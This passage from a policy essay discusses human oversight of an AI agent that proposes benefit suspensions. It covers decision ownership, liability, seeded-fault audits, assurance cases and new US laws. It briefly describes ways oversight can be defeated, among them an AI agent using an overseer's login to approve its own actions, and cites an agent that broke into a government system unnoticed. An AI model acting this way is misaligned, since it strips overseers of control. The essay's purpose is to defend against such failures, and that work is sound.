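The head of payments also needs the right to refuse to restart the agent. Suppose the supplier replaces Release 4.2 with Release 4.3. The old test no longer covers the agent, and a new one takes ten working days. The director has reasonable grounds for wanting to restart at once. The agent's proposals normally include 570 sound suspensions a day, so over ten days the office might delay as many as 5,700 and keep paying people who aren't entitled to the money. But the office has no current evidence that its caseworkers can catch the new release's mistakes. The head of payments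 should be able to keep the agent off until the test is complete, or let it make proposals that take effect only when a caseworker approves them.

Somebody will eventually overrule the decision owner, and in a public office an elected minister may be entitled to. The organisation could then require whoever overrules her to do so in writing and to become the decision owner until the test is complete. This would stop a director from making the decision and leaving her with the blame, though it wouldn't prevent a bad decision.

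With these powers in place, it's easier to say who should answer when a claimant wrongly loses her money:

| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| A caseworker with 30 files and enough time approved one unread | The caseworker |
| She had 80 files, and the head of payments could have slowed the agent | The head of payments |
| The head of payments slowed the agent, and the director reversed the decision | The director |
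| The supplier changed the agent without telling the office | The software company |
| A caseworker checked properly, under the tested conditions, and missed a subtle bad match | Nobody personally, but the office must repay the claimant |

The first row applies to an isolated lapse. If half the caseworkers approve files without reading them, the job or its supervision is flawed, and the head of payments should have found out.

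Any guarantee below 100% allows the uncomfortable case in the last row. Even if the caseworkers catch 95% of wrong suspensions, one or two people a day still lose their money. Looking for a culprit each time would make caseworkers stop far more sound suspensions to protect themselves, and it wouldn't show the office whether its system works. The claimant needs the money back quickly, whether or not anyone was careless, and whoever approved the 95% target should be prepared to defend it to her.

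### Could an owner escape by pleading incapacity?

If ownership depends on the capacity to oversee, a manager can say after every failure that she lacked that capacity because she had too few staff, the test was out of date, or the supplier was slow. She might even prefer not to know how many faults her caseworkers miss, so that she can plead ignorance later.

A decision owner who has the power to refuse to let an agent run has to use it before any harm occurs. She can't wait until afterward to object that the test had lapsed. If she knew about the lapse and let the agent run anyway, the lapse is evidence against her. If she didn't know, she has to explain why, since keeping track of the test was part of her job.

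A more careful manager might leave the agent running and send the director a memo every month saying that she needs more caseworkers. If she could have slowed the agent herself, the memo should count for little at an inquiry, because asking for help isn't a substitute for using a power she already has. If she had no such power, the memo is a good defence. It is also evidence that the office had no real owner below the director, who should then answer for that.

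The UK's financial regulators have to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. This protects managers from blame for everything that happens under them, but it can be difficult to prove when the evidence is in the firm's own files. It seems fair to ask more of the owner under a human control guarantee. She should be able to produce the current test, the staffing record and her decisions about the agent's limits, all of which she needs anyway to do the job. If she can't, the office has good reason to presume that she wasn't exercising control. A criminal court should still require the prosecution to prove its case.

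### Would company liability be enough?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. Supporters can argue that this makes a named owner unnecessary. They can say that the victim doesn't have to work out which employee made the mistake, the company has a financial reason to take precautions, and no junior employee takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. UK law already does something similar for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

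This compensates people better than suing a head of payments, who couldn't afford to repay thousands of claimants. It also suits machines whose users can't intervene. If a manufacturer named a self-driving car's passenger as the decision owner, it would gain someone to blame without making the car any safer.

But liability depends on the damage, and a serious failure of control can cause little harm. In the Medicare case, the prime minister described the direct implications as minor. A company that had to pay only for the harm might have owed almost nothing, even though its agent had broken into a government system and the company hadn't noticed for weeks. Another agent that goes unnoticed for that long might reach something more valuable than statistics. Strict liability is also a weaker incentive for a public office, which compensates people with taxpayers' money.

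The threat of having to pay later must also influence someone who can act now. A company can stop an agent only through an employee with the authority to do so or an automatic limit that an employee has set. If nobody knows whose job that is, staff may spend crucial hours asking one another for permission, however much the company stands to lose. The TSB case shows that a legal system can penalise both the company and an individual. Regulators fined the bank more than £48 million for the failed migration and separately fined Abarca for his part in it. Those fines didn't restore customers' access to their accounts on the day of the migration. Someone at the bank would have had to postpone the migration to keep the accounts available.

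## How an auditor could check the guarantee

An auditor must check whether the records kept by the head of payments match what happens in the office. Auditors generally ask three things about a control: whether its design would prevent the harm if everyone followed it, whether the organisation has put it in place, and whether it worked over a period such as the past three months, which they call operating effectiveness.

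An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, applies these questions to policies that promise human review of an AI system's outputs. It warns that organisations move too quickly from one question to the next. A policy mentions a review, so managers assume that the review exists, and a ticked box then persuades them that it works. In the benefits office, each question needs its own evidence:

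| Question | Evidence | What would make the answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Would the design work? | The written requirement, the caseworkers' screen, the staffing calculation | Three caseworkers for 600 cases a day |
| Is it in place? | Software settings, permissions, rosters, a caseworker cancelling a suspension while the auditor watches | The live system waits one hour before it suspends a payment, instead of four |
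| Did it work over the period? | Seeded faults, queue logs, expert review of approved suspensions | Caseworkers stopped only 80% of the seeded faults |

The article suggests judging the design by tracing a control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing is easy to get wrong with an agent, because someone who approves a task at the start hasn't necessarily approved the data the agent later consults, the messages it sends or the records it changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit also state when a person must review a result, and whether that person may correct the result, reject it, let the system continue or stop the system.

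### Letting a checklist fail an office but never pass it

An auditor could answer the first two questions mostly with a checklist, but the third needs a test of real overseers, which costs far more. Langer and colleagues suggest adding such a test when the checklist result is unclear.

An auditor could combine the checklist with a seeded-fault test more safely by using the checklist only to reject a guarantee. If caseworkers have no cancel button, for example, the auditor can reject the guarantee without paying for a test. An office that has everything on the list would still have to take the test.

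Small organisations may struggle to pay for this. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI, and suggest drawing on combined results from many studies. The software company could run one large test across several customers, comparing screens and training methods, and each customer could then confirm the result with its own small test. But the large test's results would apply only to similar arrangements of people and software. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before deployment, reports the reliability, review burden and cost of a specific combination of human and AI instead of certifying the agent alone.

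Even a small local test can expose a serious problem. Suppose the benefits office gives each of its 20 caseworkers one seeded fault and investigates if together they miss three or more. A team that catches 71% of faults would trigger an investigation about 96% of the time, compared with about 8% for a team that catches 95%. Twenty faults are too few to support a claim of 95%, so a small office relying on this test alone would have to guarantee a lower catch rate. The benefits office could use it as a monthly check between full tests.

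### Writing down who does what

Before testing anyone, the auditor needs to know who is meant to oversee what. Gaube and colleagues offer their documentation template to auditors, developers and regulators. One part describes the task, including its risks, the AI system's known failures, the people who use it and the rules they work under. Another covers the overseers' skills, authority, tools and reporting lines. The last part sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation can complete the two parts about overseers separately for people who handle individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce legal duties.

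Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases, including an AI system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. The system transcribes answers less accurately when the sound is poor, especially if English isn't the applicant's first language, so it may score those applicants too low. A hiring manager decides whether to use each score, a technician watches the overall results, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

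Documenting the roles and decision thresholds showed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the completed template, the technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring system, but neither has a stated point at which they must. All the overseers are told to use their training and discretion.

An auditor reading the same document would probably notice a conflict of interest too. The hiring manager has to check whether each score is adequate, but also has to fill posts quickly. The document lists limited time as a reason bad scores may go undetected. However, it doesn't state what share of bad scores the manager should catch or the minimum time to spend on each applicant, so the company could fill in every box without making a claim that a test could refute.

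The template is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. In the benefits office, it might show that the caseworkers and their supervisor each expect the other to report a sudden run of bad matches. The auditor could then seed such a run and see whether the head of payments hears about it.

### An assurance case for the benefits office

An assurance case is a structured argument like the safety cases in the draft vehicle rules, but it can also cover properties such as security or reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a top claim that rests on sub-claims, each supported by evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on assuring robots and similar machines, says the top claim should identify the versions, tasks, operating conditions, lines of authority and acceptable risk.

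The benefits office's top claim could be that its caseworkers meet the written requirement for mismatched wages, with Release 4.2 and at the tested workload. Part of the argument beneath it might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows enough to recognise a bad match | The auditor plants mismatched wages in the source records and checks what appears on the screen | Some strangers share a claimant's name, birth date and city |
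| Caseworkers can judge a claim without the agent | An unaided test on seeded faults | Their skills may fade before the next test |
| They have enough time | Rosters and queue logs | Several may fall ill at once |
| They catch faults in ordinary work | Unannounced seeded faults | The agent may develop a new kind of fault |
| The agent stops if a condition lapses | A drill in which the auditor removes caseworkers from the roster | The roster may be wrong |

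The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) explains why the second row matters. An overseer with no source of knowledge outside the system, such as training or separate records, may simply click "OK", so the system itself needs stronger assurance.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out how to handle each one. Reviewers gather evidence on whether the doubt is justified, and they can dismiss it if it isn't. Otherwise, the organisation has to change the argument or the system. The top claim lacks support until reviewers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

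*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this approach to an example company, RobotCorp. It withdraws a step in the argument about equivalent oversight for lack of evidence. It also lists an unresolved doubt, or open defeater, that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, but cautions that an open defeater doesn't show that the whole case will fail.

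That is reasonable for a case that relies on several safeguards, as RobotCorp's does. But for a human control guarantee, the doubt about speed contradicts the top claim, which is that correction will happen in time. The benefits office can leave open whether caseworkers would notice a misread tenancy agreement, because its claim covers only wages, but it has to show that they have time to stop a suspension.

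The auditor also has to check whether pieces of evidence share a weakness. If the software company wrote both the caseworkers' exam and the seeded faults from the same list of known errors, passing both shows little more than passing one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

### An audit plan

The following plan covers three months, or about 60 working days. The order of the steps matters because interviews and drills would alert the staff to the audit.

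1. **Documents.** The auditor reads the requirement, the completed template, the last test, the contract with the software company and the settings of the live system. Any difference between the written version of the agent and the one that is running ends the audit until the office explains it.
2. **Unannounced seeded faults.** Caseworkers know that the office plants faults, but not when. The auditor adds 120 over the three months, an average of two a day, so that each caseworker gets about six. A separate block in the payment software ensures that none of them affects anyone's money.
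3. **Workload records.** The auditor compares the roster with the queue log to find days on which caseworkers had more than 30 cases each or the agent made proposals too quickly. On those days the agent should have stopped making new proposals. If it kept going, the part of the requirement that deals with lapses has failed, even if no claimant was harmed.
4. **A sample of approvals.** Experts decide 400 approved suspensions again without seeing what the agent or caseworker decided. If caseworkers really catch 95% of wrong suspensions, the sample should contain about one. If they catch 71%, it should contain about six.
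5. **Interviews.** The auditor asks caseworkers separately how they would recognise a bad match, when they last stopped a suspension and what their supervisor said about it. Each caseworker also decides a file aloud without the agent's proposal.
6. **A stop drill.** At a time the head of payments doesn't know in advance, the auditor shows her a run of bad matches and times how long it takes until no further suspension can take effect. The auditor repeats the drill with her deputy while she is on leave.
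7. **The owner's record.** The auditor looks for occasions when the head of payments slowed or stopped the agent, and for days when she should have. If she never needed to, the drill and the permission records have to show that she could.

To create the seeded faults, the auditor can borrow a procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), although it was written to test the judgement of AI systems. The auditor starts with a file whose correct answer experts have established independently, keeps an untouched copy and changes one thing in the other. If the caseworker has to record a reason for stopping the suspension, the auditor can tell whether she found the planted fault or objected to something else.

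The experts should also review a sample of the suspensions that caseworkers stopped. About half of these would be sound even in an office that met both of its targets exactly, so the auditor has to compare the number of mistaken stops with all the sound suspensions that caseworkers reviewed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, so auditors should also examine individual cases. It also recommends testing the appeals process by checking whether people can find it and whether a different person reviews the case.

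The stop drill needs care because a working button may not stop everything it should. At 100 proposals an hour, up to 400 suspensions can be waiting to take effect when the head of payments presses it. If the button only blocks new proposals, those suspensions will go ahead unless caseworkers cancel them one at a time.

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for the guarantee ranks roughly as follows:

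| Evidence | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|
| Unannounced seeded faults at normal workload | They measure what the guarantee promises, for the kinds of fault tested |
| Blind expert review of approvals | It can find unexpected faults, but a sample contains few of them |
| Stop drills | They show that someone can stop the agent after noticing a problem, but not how often people notice |
| Workload, settings and decision records | They show whether the office kept to its tested conditions |
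| Interviews and exams | People may understand the agent but miss its faults in daily work |
| Policies, job descriptions and training certificates | They show what the office intended |

The ranking applies only to evidence that supports the guarantee. A kind of evidence that offers little support for the guarantee can still be decisive against it. For example, a job description is very weak evidence that the head of payments can stop the agent, but a contract that gives this power only to the supplier proves that she can't.

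### When to test again, and what a failure requires

Software updates, staff changes and signs of a problem should all lead to some retesting, though not always to a full test. The thresholds here are suggestions:

| Change | What the office does |
|---|---|
| New model version, screen or source of wage data | A full test before suspensions can again take effect without approval |
| A new caseworker | An unaided test before the person starts; a full test once a quarter of the team has changed |
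| More cases per caseworker than in the last test | Slow the agent at once, or run a full test at the higher workload |
| A complaint or review reveals a new kind of fault | Add a fault clause and test it |
| A year without any of these | A full test |

If a test fails, the head of payments must first stop new proposals. When a condition lapses, the template makes pending suspensions wait for a caseworker's approval. Doing the same after a failed test helps if caseworkers missed the faults because they ran out of time. But if they looked at the faults and didn't recognise them, they will probably approve cases with the same faults. In that case, experts should decide the pending cases without seeing the agent's proposals.

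She also has to deal with past decisions. Suppose the test suggests that caseworkers catch 80% of wrong suspensions, and suppose this has been true since the last successful test 60 working days earlier. About 360 people will have wrongly lost their money, compared with 90 at the promised rate. Their cases are among some 33,000 suspensions that caseworkers let through, too many for experts to decide again quickly. The office could start with suspensions based on wages from an employer new to the claimant's file, and write to the other suspended claimants to explain how to object.

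Finally, she needs to find out why the caseworkers failed, fix the cause, and order a full test with new faults. If the result was merely inconclusive, the office may not have to do the same search through past decisions.

### How an audit can mislead

Caseworkers may recognise the planted files. Invented claimants might have unusually tidy histories, or account numbers from the same batch. Before the audit, the auditor can mix seeded files with real ones and ask former caseworkers to pick out the fakes. If they do better than chance, the auditor needs to make the files more realistic. The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* also compares performance under ordinary conditions with performance during an explicit audit. The benefits office could tell half its caseworkers that an audit was under way that week. If those caseworkers caught 95% of faults and the others caught 75%, an announced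 test would overstate everyday performance by 20 percentage points.

The software company knows the agent well, so the auditor should consider the faults it suggests for the test. But the company has a reason to suggest faults that its screen makes obvious, so the auditor should choose the final set and take most of it from complaints, expert reviews and other offices' mistakes. The company shouldn't see the final set until the test is over.

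An office that expects a test may bring in extra staff or ask the agent's operators to slow it down. Spreading the faults randomly over three months makes this harder, because the office would have to keep up the better conditions the whole time. The auditor can also compare how long caseworkers spend on each case on days with and without seeded faults. If they spent 12 minutes per case on days with faults and four on other days, somebody probably knew the schedule.

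Someone may also attack the oversight process itself. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examine this risk with a standard method for finding security threats. An attacker could use a stolen login to act as an overseer, alter the information overseers see, pressure them, or cut their connection so that they can't intervene. An AI agent with access to an overseer's login could even approve its own actions. Ditz and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, training, encryption, intrusion detection, and simulated attacks by specialists. They derive the threats from a general model of oversight, so they can't say how common such attacks are.

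For the benefits office, this means the agent shouldn't be able to change the logs or read the list of seeded faults, and caseworkers need a second way to reach the payment system. Otherwise, a successful attack could weaken oversight while making the audit results look better.

Auditors may also hesitate to fail a client who pays them. A regulator could assign the auditor from an approved list, and the office could pay a fixed fee in advance. A different auditor could repeat a small part of the work each year. Publishing the test plan and results would help too, if the office kept the remaining seeded faults secret.

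### Who can require an audit

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system for deciding benefits assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check. The assessment must cover Article 14, which concerns people's ability to oversee the system. But it examines the product, not how many caseworkers a particular office has.

Illinois has gone further on independence by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The governor signed the requirement into law as Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 and cover the law's provisions on "frontier AI frameworks" (DLA Piper, 2026). An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines these frameworks as a developer's protocols for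 managing catastrophic risks.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the topics that a developer's framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The list doesn't include the capacity of human overseers. A developer could cover that capacity under governance or internal use, and would then have to do what it wrote, because the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website requires developers to comply with the framework they publish. An auditor could test a promise that staff would catch 95% of dangerous actions within 15 minutes, but would find it much harder to fail a developer that promised only "appropriate human oversight".

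A California law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not have financial or other ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate a job with an organisation while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, Senate Bill 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

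These rules could make an audit of human oversight more trustworthy, but the summary of AB 1405 mentions no duty to test overseers. A registered, independent and honest auditor could still examine only documents.

Developers have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators would be well placed to plant faults among the alerts that a developer's staff review, but they would need the developer's permission. The pledges are voluntary, as is the AI accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and no regulator can enforce either.

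The benefits office could use its contract, without waiting for a law, to require the software company to supply test copies of the agent, report every change and accept the results of an outside audit. The minister responsible for benefits could require every office to include the same terms, which would also let the offices share the cost of designing the faults.
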